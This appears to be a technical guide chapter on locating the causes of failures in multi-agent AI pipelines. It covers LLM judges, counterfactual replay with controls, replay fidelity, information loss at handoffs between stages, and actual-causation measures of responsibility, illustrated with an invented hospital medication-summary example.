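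Once a failure is certain, it makes sense to ask the judge for several suspects in order, with a quotation from the log for each. ReCast put the right step first in 36% of the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant, and among its first five in 78%. Many of these runs are short, though, so five random steps might include the right one about half the time. In a run of 50 steps, a reliable list of five would save an investigator a lot of reading. The steps on either side of each suspect are also worth checking, because GPT-5.5 often named a step near the right one.

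Repeating the question shows how stable the answer is. When *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* gave its judges the same 20 runs three times, GPT-5.5 gave identical answers for only six runs and o3 for only five, while the GPT-6 judges did so for 15 and 19. A stable answer can still be wrong, since a model may misread the log the same way each time, so asking a second model is more informative than asking the first one a third time.

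A team can also test the judge on the team's past failures, where engineers have already found and repaired the cause. It should compare the judge with a very simple rule, such as always naming the extractor. If most of the hospital's past failures began at extraction, a judge that names the extractor in 70% of cases may not be using the logs at all.

For the apixaban run, a useful list might look like this:

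| Suspect | Evidence in the log | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The notes give a restart date and the list does not | Run it again with an instruction that asks for planned changes |
| Checker | It passed a draft with no restart date | Give it the notes and see whether it rejects the draft |
| Retriever | None, since the note with the date reached the extractor | Remove it from the list |

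The log is enough to settle the last row without an experiment. An investigator should make such checks first, because they take a minute and a judge can misquote a log. The other two rows contain predictions about what would happen if something changed, and rereading the log can't confirm them. To test them, someone has to make the change and run the pipeline, which is the requirement in the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026).

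## Testing a suspected stage by running the pipeline again

Counterfactual replay means restoring a run to an earlier point, changing one thing, and letting it continue to see whether the outcome changes. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging multi-agent systems, uses this to test each hypothesis about what caused a failure.

### The procedure and its control

1. Restore everything the pipeline could read or change to its state just before the suspected step.
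2. Replace one thing. This can be the step's output, such as the medication list, or the component behind it, such as the extractor's prompt.
3. Let the rest of the pipeline run to the end without further help, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Repeat this several times from the same point, because a model's output can vary between identical calls.
5. Return to the same point, put the original action back, and let the pipeline continue the same number of times.

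The runs in the last step are the control. They are necessary because a restarted run can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the replacement. The later models make their random choices again, and this time they may avoid the mistake. The effect of the replacement is the difference between the two success rates:

```
effect = successes with the replacement / runs with the replacement
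         - successes with the original action / control runs
```

An investigator can replace the list to test whether it affected the result, or replace the prompt to test whether a repair the team could deploy would work. A replacement output should be one the component could have produced from its own input. If an investigator writes a perfect summary and substitutes it for the draft, the run will succeed no matter which stage lost the date.

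*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark by Canale and Soulis (2026), includes an example. An agent in a simulated online shop handled a customer's late deliveries, but its email to the customer failed an automatic check. When the researchers substituted a better email, the agent went on to complete the task in five runs out of five, compared with one out of five with the original email. The substitution therefore raised the completion rate by 80 percentage points.

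Five runs on each side leave a lot of uncertainty. These are approximate 95% intervals for that result and for two invented ones, calculated with a standard formula (Newcombe's):

| Successes with replacement | Successes in control | Effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 | +19 to +96 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +40 | −16 to +73 |
| 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | +80 | +53 to +92 |

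The first result is decent evidence that the email mattered, but the true effect could be anywhere from modest to nearly total. The second is compatible with no effect, so an investigator who gets a result like it should run more continuations before asking anyone to change a component.

### How well models' diagnoses hold up

ReplayRCA uses this difference to score models that diagnose failures. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and named one step and one replacement action. The researchers then restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. A program scored the results by comparing the shop's final records with the correct ones, so the score didn't depend on another model's output. The software also discarded or shortened the free text in the replacement actions, so the diagnosing models couldn't use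 it to give the agent a plan.

The researchers deliberately chose 62 failures that usually recurred when the agent tried again. The agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at each task, and it had succeeded at most once in five when restarted at its first irreversible action. The best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with an interval from 40 to 63, and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model. There were five failures that no model repaired, and some of these may need more than one correction.

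When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a control for this, a useless diagnosis at those steps would have received credit for the same success.

Replay also removes much of the advantage of always blaming the last step, a rule that did very well on some of the labels Naagarajan and Streif examined. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. (They also tested models supervising runs as they happened, and the same model did worse at that than at diagnosing failures afterwards.)

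Canale and Soulis warn that a repair can work without correcting the original cause. In their example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 could save the run, but so could correcting the amount at step 40, and both repairs count under their score. In the hospital case, a clinician could similarly save the run by adding the date to the draft, although the date disappeared earlier. An investigator therefore still needs the trace to find where the error began.

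The benchmark covers one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. By design, it also excludes intermittent failures, which often puzzle engineers most.

### Why everything after a changed step changes too

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model. Each action depends on what the agent has seen so far and on chance, each tool result depends on the action, and the outcome depends on the whole run. An investigator can resample an action from the agent's model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch the agent to another model. In every case, the agent then chooses each later action again. Because those choices involve chance, the same change can lead to different outcomes, so the investigator has to estimate how often the run fails.

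This creates a problem for anyone who tests steps by drawing them again. Suppose the hospital's extractor includes the restart date in 40% of runs on the same notes, while the other stages behave identically every time. Starting from a failed run, the investigator would find:

| First stage to run again | Later stages that also run again | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Extractor, drafter, checker | 40% |
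| Extractor | Drafter, checker | 40% |
| Drafter | Checker | 0% |

The retriever appears as responsible as the extractor, although it returned the right notes. Rerunning it helps only because the extractor then runs again too. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the extractor. Rerunning the pipeline from a later step doesn't rescue the run. The rule needs enough runs, since with only a few the extractor's interval might include zero by chance.

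The ReplayRCA example seems to show the same effect. Three runs out of five succeeded when the researchers replayed the agent's original step before the email, which was a small refund, compared with one in five when they replayed the email itself. This is probably because the agent wrote a new email after the replayed refund.

Rerunning a step unchanged cannot reveal a mistake that the component always makes. If the extractor's instruction causes it to drop the date every time, all three rows of the table will show 0%. The investigator then has to substitute a different list or a different instruction.

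This limitation affects how to interpret *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, which restarted coding agents from just before and just after each of 95 steps that judges had blamed. At 64 of them, the chance of success was no lower after the step than before it. Many of those steps were probably harmless, but some may have been mistakes that the agent would nearly always have made at that point. The measurements also took a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

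Shah has validated Causal Agent Replay only on synthetic models, which are small artificial systems with a cause planted in them. The method correctly identified the middle step of a three-step system as the one that decided the outcome. This is a sensible first test because the right answer is known, but it can't show how well the method works on a real pipeline with dozens of steps and unreliable tools.

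### Repairs that happen by chance

The simplest response to a failed run is to run the whole pipeline again. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 536 failures by three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. With up to three complete reruns and no guidance, the systems succeeded on only 6.9% of the failed tasks.

The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, even though the model's temperature was zero, a setting many people expect to give repeatable results. A single rerun after a change is therefore weak evidence of whether the change worked.

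A successful rerun can also leave the original fault in place. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run never found the weather observations. An unguided rerun didn't find them either, but it gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general historical patterns. With only the final answer on record, a reviewer would have counted this as a repair.

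Luan and colleagues did much better with SymTrace, which keeps the recorded run up to a suspicious step, adds advice about the apparent problem, and continues from there. With one attempt per failure, it repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% when it intervened at a random step without advice. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the advice.

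A method without a control can easily blame a step that didn't cause the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three replacements for each step and gives the step a responsibility score of 1 if any of them turns failure into success. Suppose an agent restarted at some step would succeed one time in five whatever it did there. Even if the replacements made no difference, there would be a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of the three runs succeeded and the step received the full score.

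CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures, but two details make that figure hard to compare with the others. On tasks that required web searches, a model predicted whether each replacement would have worked, and the agent did not run again. The model that wrote the repairs could also see the correct answer, although its prompt told it not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on one search benchmark, where the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures. Investigators should avoid writing replacements that contain information the component didn't have.

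### What the log must contain

SymTrace illustrates what a replay needs. It restarts the original software, and whenever that software calls a model or a tool, it returns the recorded response instead of making a new call. Before doing so, it checks that the new request matches the recorded one in content and position, and it stops at the first mismatch. When it reaches the suspected step, it switches to live calls. For this to work, the log must contain more than the full model and tool calls that a good trace already holds. It also needs:

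- the task, the starting state of any files or databases, and the versions of the code and settings;
- the order in which the calls happened, since some stages may run at the same time;
- anything else that affected the run, such as the date or a person's input.

The starting state is the item most likely to be missing. For instance, if the retriever searched the live patient record, the investigator needs a copy of the record as it was at that moment.

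It is also easy to forget to save the position in the random number sequence, because ordinary software, not only the model, uses random numbers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports an experiment with simulated tools that failed at random. The researchers saved 24 states from runs of different tasks, restored exact copies, and continued each with a fixed script. With a tool failure rate of 20%, the continuations differed from the original run for 20 of the 24 states. Copies of the same state still matched each other every time, because they all started at the same wrong point in the random number sequence. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing two replays with each other can miss this kind of error, so an investigator should compare an unchanged replay with the original run before changing anything.

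### Why a replay may not match the original run

The most familiar obstacle is random sampling. A seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, can make them repeatable if the provider accepts one. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed does not prevent numerical differences that arise on the server.

Those differences come from batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers, which a chip may calculate as (a + b) + (c + d) or by adding them one after another. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding in pairs gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Adding one at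 a time gives 100, because the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 after adding each 0.4. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but one can occasionally change which token the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token.

Server software can prevent this by always adding in the same order, but the existing methods that Zhao and colleagues measured cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Their own method is much faster, though it guarantees identical output only when the hardware, software and model stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the loss of speed may be why people mostly use repeatable serving for debugging and verification. Turning it on for an investigation makes the replays match one another, but they may still differ from an original run that used ordinary batching.

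A team that runs its own model has more control over reruns than one that rents access. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a small test in which a server under the researchers' control reproduced all 34 calls exactly. A hosted model given identical requests and seeds reproduced none of four calls, though the service may have ignored the seed.

Providers also replace models. The name in a request may be an alias that points to different versions over time. Luan and colleagues could record only the name they requested, because nothing in their records confirmed which version produced the responses. Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can run it again. A team that may have to investigate old failures could use a model whose weights it can download and keep, at least for the most important stages.

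Search indexes change for reasons such as new documents or a different ranking method, so repeating a search may return different documents. If the suspected stage comes after the search, the investigator can supply the logged documents instead of searching again. Testing the search itself requires a saved copy of the old index.

A replay must not repeat actions that can't be undone, such as emailing the hospital's summary to a family doctor. The usual solution is to run it in a copy of the system with simulated tools, such as an outbox that stores messages without sending them. Tool calls before the change can reuse their recorded responses, but later calls may make requests that were never logged, and the simulation must handle those too. Returning a recorded success message also doesn't recreate the original effect. Luan and colleagues note that if the original run created a record in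 another system and the replay only returns "record created", a later stage that looks for the record won't find it. Shah's method doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

### What an approximate replay can still show

Whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 reruns matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised the number to 68.

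Most of the mismatches under the declared settings made little difference to the final result. In 25 of the 29 cases, the first difference was in the text about when a login expired. In the other four, the printed output and test results matched, but the database contents differed. An investigator who compared only the visible output would have rejected many usable replays and accepted those four. The database difference might not matter for finding a lost sentence, but it would if a later stage read the affected records.

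An inexact replay can still be informative if the replacement and control runs take place under the same conditions. What it shows depends on what has changed since the original run:

| Difference from the original run | What the comparison can still show |
|---|---|
| Random sampling or batching | How much the replacement changes the success rate, but not how this particular run would have ended |
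| Newer model | Whether the replacement helps the pipeline as it would run now |
| Logged documents instead of a new search | Whether later stages handle those documents correctly, but not why the search chose them |
| Simulated tools | Whether the replacement helps, if the real tools would respond in the same way |

The control also tests how well the replay approximates the original run. If the control usually fails in the same way as the original, the replay has probably preserved whatever caused the failure. If it usually succeeds, either something important has changed or the original failure was unlucky, and a replacement can improve little. The investigator should report that result too, because it limits the conclusions about the suspected stage.

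When a provider has retired the model, the recorded outputs become the main evidence of what happened. Suppose the successor to the extractor's model includes the restart date every time. This suggests that upgrading the model would help, but the instruction may still have been at fault, because a better model may cope with poor wording.

### Testing one stage from its logged input

For a fixed pipeline, the easiest experiment is often to run only the suspected stage. The span for the extractor contains the stage's complete input, so the investigator can send that text to the same model repeatedly and read the lists it returns. This doesn't require restoring a database, and it sends nothing to a patient or doctor.

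The investigator should start with the original instruction, "List each drug and its current status", and then try one that also asks for planned changes. An invented test with 20 runs of each might give these results:

| Instruction | Lists with the restart date |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 20 |
| Original, plus planned changes | 18 of 20 |

This would be strong evidence that the wording made the extractor omit the date on these notes. If the original instruction had produced the date in 12 of 20 runs, the omission would look more like an intermittent error, and the team might prefer to run the extraction a second time or use a better check.

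The test scores only the list, so it doesn't show whether the date would have reached the patient in the finished summary. The drafter might still leave the date out, or the pipeline's format might have no field for it. The investigator can find out by passing some of the new lists to the drafter and checker, with the original list as the control. If the fault seems to lie in what one stage passes to another, the investigator may also need to give the original notes to one later stage at a time.

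Before deploying the new instruction, the team should run it on other patients' notes, including some with no planned changes. An extractor instructed to look for restart dates may start to invent them, and a test on one patient's notes would not reveal this.

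## Failures that arise between stages

Rerunning the extractor with a new instruction can show that the old wording caused it to omit the restart date. But the extractor followed its instruction, and the later stages followed theirs, so there may be no faulty component to replace. The failure was in an interface, which is whatever one stage passes to the next. The next stage has only that information unless it receives something more.

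### A list with no place for the restart date

The hospital's medication list has one column for the drug and one for its current status, so it could record the hold on apixaban but not the restart date. An extractor that followed its instruction perfectly would still have left out the date, and neither the drafter nor the checker saw the notes.

An investigator can distinguish this from an ordinary extraction error by asking what a perfect extractor would have written under the same instruction. If the date would still be missing, the interface lost it, and a better model won't help. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that a language model extracted from real discharge summaries, includes an ordinary extraction error. One summary lists sliding-scale insulin, whose dose depends on the patient's blood sugar, but the extracted medication list omits it. Any medication list has a place for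 insulin, so the model missed it.

Notes and lists often differ in the information they can hold. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that clinic notes often record medication starts, stops and holds that may not appear in the structured history for the same visit. Before choosing a format, a team should therefore read some real notes to check for information the format would leave out.

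The hospital could add a field for planned changes, as long as the extractor's instruction asks for them and the drafter's instruction uses them. The wording of the entry also matters, because a handoff can mention a requirement without making clear that it is one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this with invented office tasks in which an action, such as sending a file outside the company, was forbidden until somebody approved it. One model call identified the missing approval, a second wrote a handoff, and a third read the handoff and chose an action. Many handoffs mentioned the approval but described it as a formality.

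The researchers replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened in this way, and the last stage chose the forbidden action in 85% of runs. The forbidden actions disappeared when the researchers added to each handoff that the action must stop, which condition was unmet, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Telling the last stage to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% of runs but left the handoffs unchanged. A correct final action can therefore hide a bad handoff that may mislead whoever reads it next.

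### How much accuracy the interfaces cost

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured what interfaces cost when nothing in the pipeline is broken. In this September study, they ran the same pipelines on mathematical problems under two conditions. In the strict condition, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the full condition, it also received the original problem. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output length stayed the same. The tax is the difference in accuracy:

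```
TAX = acc(full) - acc(strict)
```

They tested 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each test used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a set of math word problems, or MATH-500, a set of harder math problems. The largest tax in the main tests was for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in a four-stage pipeline whose first stage listed the quantities and the question. It solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict condition and 55.5% in the full condition, a tax of 40.5 percentage points. A single call to the same model, without the pipeline, solved 79.5%.

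Most models lost something. Of the 20 models that ran that pipeline, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. (The remaining model could not handle long enough texts for a fair comparison.)

The full condition also gives each stage more text, which might help regardless of content. To test this, the researchers replaced the problem with blanks, leaving at most one word. The blanked text supplied at least 60% of the extra tokens, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point on the three models they tested. They ran this control only on GSM-Hard, so the evidence is weaker for MATH-500, where the largest taxes occurred.

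A further experiment changed what one stage in a three-stage pipeline had to pass on. These are gemma-3-12B's taxes on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| What the stage had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |

An invented problem shows why the added clause helps. Ann has three times as many apples as Ben, they have 24 together, and the question is how many Ann has. A list containing "3", "24" and "How many does Ann have?" is accurate, but nobody could solve the problem from it. With lists, the added clause lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

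The exact size of the improvement probably won't carry over to other pipelines. Removing the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts reduced the loss from using the shorter list by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had such a loss. "Numerical quantities" may be a poor description of what matters in many MATH-500 problems, much as "current status" is a poor description of what matters about a drug on hold.

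The study is also limited because both benchmarks are mathematical and the models are small by the standards of late 2026, although gemma-4-12B, one of the newest tested, still lost 37 points. On the one other task the researchers could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons. Popular agent frameworks, in their usual settings, pass on more of the history than the strict condition does. On average, even the full pipelines did worse than a single call, so a team needs some other reason to divide the work, such as a lookup that a model can't do.

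### Finding the loss by showing one stage the original

The same comparison can locate the loss:

1. Run a set of test cases in the strict condition and record the accuracy.
2. Give the original input to one later stage, change nothing else, and run the cases again.
3. Subtract the first accuracy from the second. The result is that stage's share of the gain: `STAGE_TAX(i) = acc(only stage i receives the original) - acc(strict)`.
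4. Repeat for each of the other later stages.

Suppose the hospital tries this on 100 test patients, 50 of whom have a planned medication change. A run succeeds if no incomplete summary goes out, either because the draft is complete or because the checker rejects it. The invented results are:

| Stages that also receive the notes | Successful runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – |
| Drafter | 92 | 42 |
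| Checker | 80 | 30 |
| Drafter and checker | 95 | 45 |

The separate gains add up to 72, more than the 45 from changing both stages, because either change can prevent the same failure. These gains show which change would help most, but dividing the blame between the stages needs a different calculation. Giving the drafter the notes would add about 8 cents to the cost of a summary at the prices used earlier, while a new field in the list would add only a few tokens.

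If only one stage can receive the original, a later stage can be the better choice, although many builders would choose the earliest because everything later depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a four-stage pipeline in which the second stage condensed the problem before passing it to the third. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the original problem to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing it to the second lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Showing it to the third stage worked better for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it to the second stage was worse than showing it to neither for all seven.

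The likely reason is that the second stage is still instructed to condense, so its output again omits whatever it gained from the original. The same applies to the hospital's extractor, which already has the notes, so sending them again would not help. The repair has to change what the extractor passes on or give the notes to a later stage.

The researchers also tried to predict which stage would lose accuracy from the prompts alone. Their rule was that, after a lossy interface, a stage told to output only an expression would lose accuracy, while one told to reason step by step would not. Before running two new pipelines, they recorded their predictions and decided that two failures among the four decisive predictions would refute the rule. Three failed, and the fourth test was void. On gemma-3-12B, the reasoning stage lost 46 points of accuracy and the other stage only 9, the reverse of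 the prediction. Reading the prompts is a good way to identify stages that might lose accuracy, but a team has to measure the stages to know which one does.

A checker without the original input can fail to correct errors, and can even make a working pipeline less accurate. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a wrong result in the first stage of a mathematical pipeline and added an inspector. On four small models, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector had the original problem than when it didn't. Without the problem, the inspector corrected nothing on two of the models, and on the other two it lowered the accuracy of a fault-free pipeline by 19 and 13 points. Passing along all the earlier stages' outputs did not make up for the missing problem, because those outputs included the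 planted error.

### Whether stronger models avoid the problem

Larger models lose less information at handoffs, but most still lose some. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) has models build AI applications for simulated business users. In its own agent system, an orchestrator delegates the coding to a sub-agent, which has access only to the orchestrator's request and the workspace files. The finished application receives attachments in a field called `file_data`. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had this field name but never passed it on. In one build by Claude Opus 4.8, the sub-agent's code looked for `content`, `data` or `b64` instead, so the application never received the contract it was supposed to review.

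Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each had 18 builds that needed the name, and neither model lost it in any of them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four builds, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight. The researchers plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, which seems better than relying on a model to repeat it.

Passing everything to the next stage is usually best if there is room. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had six models continue half-finished synthetic tasks. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 45% of tasks when it received only the latest part of the transcript, 52% when it received a structured summary of the same length, and 58% when it received the full history. The three methods ranked in the same order for all six models.

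Choosing the best component for each stage doesn't guarantee that they will work together. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a diagnostic system built from the top performer at each task. It did well on measures of process and cost but reached only 67.7% diagnostic accuracy, a problem that scores for separate stages would not have revealed. The paper attributes the low accuracy partly to the diagnostic agent handling information from unfamiliar partners poorly.

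### Incidents that no component monitor noticed

In *Compound AI System Reliability* (October 2026), Paul and Nandy analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. In their opening example, someone rebuilt the search index of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The rebuild changed how the system scaled the numbers it used to compare texts, and after that 40% of the top results were irrelevant. The retriever still returned documents, the generator still wrote fluent answers, and every health check passed. But answer quality had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody noticed for eleven days.

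In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed all its health checks. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found a similar share in a separate collection, where 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents set off no alert.

Some failures between components first show up in the bill. In one of the 150 incidents, a tool returned a badly formatted response and the orchestrator kept retrying, which cost $2,400 in a weekend. The retry code didn't increase the delay between attempts, and its list of errors not worth retrying didn't include this one.

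These figures are only a rough guide to how often such failures happen. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from open-source projects, mostly around two popular frameworks, and 53 from a small number of companies. To be included, an incident needed a documented cause and either a visible effect on users or an alert to on-call staff, so the collection excludes silent failures that nobody found. It also includes faults within a single component, so 51% is not the share of failures caused by interfaces.

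People often discover these failures by looking at the output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents in one personal-assistant system, and people found about 70% of them this way. In one, the system stored an error page with the text for a later stage, where a language model turned it into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the longest arose between components, where no test ran. Wu operates the system and classified the incidents without independent reviewers, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

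Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug introduced into the company's coding assistant on March 26, 2026. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but it kept clearing it on every later turn. The model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and the company fixed the bug on April 10. The bug also made the service reuse less cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Logging the number of cached tokens for each call might have helped reveal the bug sooner.

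### What to log and check at an interface

A log of what each stage received can miss information lost between stages. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults. The software around its model cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results to a fixed length. In the shortened results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another, later in the text, reached it in only 4.7%. The researchers could measure this because their records held both the full and shortened results. Two of the seven agent frameworks they examined cut text by position in a similar way.

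The final answer may not reveal such a loss either. In a controlled test with the cutting turned on, the agent named the right culprit in all 15 runs but typically made 28% more tool calls. It could find the answer another way, whereas a drafter whose only source is the medication list can't recover what was cut.

For each interface, then, the record should include:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
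|---|---|
| The output as the sender produced it and the input as the receiver got it | Text that software cut or changed on the way |
| The length of both, and any limit | Repeated cutting at the same point |
| The version of the format and of the components on each side | A change to one side only |
| Search scores over time | An index that no longer suits the queries |
| Relevant information that the sender had nowhere to put | A missing field |

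The last row requires a small change to the pipeline. The hospital could add a "does not fit" field to the list and tell the extractor to use it for anything important about a drug that the other columns can't hold. A planned restart would probably appear there, and frequent entries of the same kind would be a reason to add a column.

If the logs record both sides of the interface, an investigator can use the rule that *AppSci-Bench* applies to its builds. If the sender never had the information, the loss happened earlier. If the sender had it but didn't pass it on, it was lost in the handoff. If the receiver got it and still went wrong, the receiver made the error. A program can apply this rule to exact field names, but medical text needs a person or a model to compare the meaning, because "restart on day 3" might be reworded as "resume on Thursday".

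A team can also check what passes between components while the pipeline runs. Paul and Nandy used checks such as a minimum average similarity between a question and the retrieved documents. These checks caught 73% of the silent faults they planted in a six-component test system and added about 0.12 seconds to a typical request. Both figures come from that one system. A similarity threshold may also need resetting whenever the index changes.

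The most direct way to check for loss of information that must never go missing is to put known examples into the pipeline and count how many get through. The hospital could regularly run 50 invented patients, each with a restart date in the notes, and count the dates at each interface. With the current list, it would find all 50 dates in the retrieved notes but probably none in the medication lists or the drafts.

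## Dividing responsibility among several components

In the apixaban run, the medication list left out the restart date and the checker never received the notes. Fixing either problem would probably have prevented the failure, so an investigator who must name a single component will leave out another that contributed. The table lists this case and four others where naming one component describes the failure poorly.

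| What happened | Invented example | Problem with naming one component |
|---|---|---|
| Two faults, both needed | The list lacks the date and the checker can't see the notes | Repairing the other one would also have worked |
| Two faults, either one enough | Two checkers both wrongly reject a good summary | Repairing one changes nothing |
| A fault with no effect | The extractor lists a wrong dose, but the software discards that list and retries | The most obvious mistake in the log did no harm |
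| A check that nobody made | Hospital policy requires a pharmacist's review, and nobody does one | The log has no entry to point to |
| No fault | A blood test changes the advice after the patient has gone home | There is nobody to name |

Some of these are much more common than others, at least in factories. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, collected 42 public records of robot accidents. Eleven involved a missing safeguard, and eleven involved a single wrong command. Whenever several things failed together, the accident would not have happened without all of them, so there were no cases in which either of two faults would have been enough. AI pipelines may fail differently, but the apixaban run fits the more common pattern.

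### Repairing one component at a time

The apixaban example assumes that if the checker had rejected the draft, somebody would have corrected it before the patient left. In a second invented failure, the hospital sends each finished summary to two checkers, one for doses and one for drug interactions, and either can hold it back. Both wrongly reject a good summary, and the patient goes home without one.

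| Repair | Apixaban run | Two-checker run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Either component alone | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both components | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If an investigator repairs each component on its own and reruns the pipeline, the results will implicate both components in the apixaban run and neither in the two-checker run. The second result is more dangerous because the investigator may conclude that both checkers work and look elsewhere. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* picks the one that reduces the failure most, but in the two-checker run neither correction reduces it at all, so they tie.

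The remedy is to test combinations of repairs as well. Four components have only 15 combinations, but 20 have more than a million. In a run with many components, the investigator would have to limit the search to those that the trace gives some reason to suspect.

### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as this patient's missing date, rather than of a general tendency. Under the usual legal test, something is a cause if the event would not have happened "but for" it. Both weaknesses in the apixaban run pass this test. In the two-checker run neither rejection passes, although it would be odd to say that nothing caused the failure.

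In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl deal with this by describing a situation with variables and equations. Let F be 1 if the run fails. Let E be 1 if the list omits the date, and C be 1 if the checker can't see the notes. For the other run, let A be 1 if the dose checker rejects the summary, and B be 1 if the interaction checker rejects it.

```
apixaban run:      F = 1 if E = 1 and C = 1
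two-checker run:   F = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1
```

The investigator may then change other variables before applying the but-for test. If the interaction checker had accepted the summary (B = 0), the failure would have depended on the dose checker, so the dose checker's rejection is an actual cause. By the same argument, the interaction checker's rejection is also an actual cause. Halpern and Pearl restrict which changes the investigator may make. In particular, a change must not prevent the failure while the supposed cause is still in place.

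Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The paper's example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is critical and has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

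In the apixaban run, no other change is needed, so the extractor and the checker each have a degree of 1. In the two-checker run, one other change is needed, so each checker has a degree of 1/2. These degrees aren't shares and needn't add up to 1. They are most useful for planning repairs, because repairing a component with a degree of 1 would have prevented the failure on its own, while with a degree of 1/2 the team would have had to repair something else too.

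Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree of responsibility can also measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has a degree of 1 for a good outcome, the outcome depended on that component working.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified the definition. One or more facts X are an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
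2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Under this version, the investigator can't assume that the interaction checker accepted the summary, because the checker actually rejected it. Preventing the failure requires changing both rejections, so the pair is the cause and each rejection is part of it. Each rejection's degree of responsibility is still 1/2 if the formula uses the size of the smallest cause.

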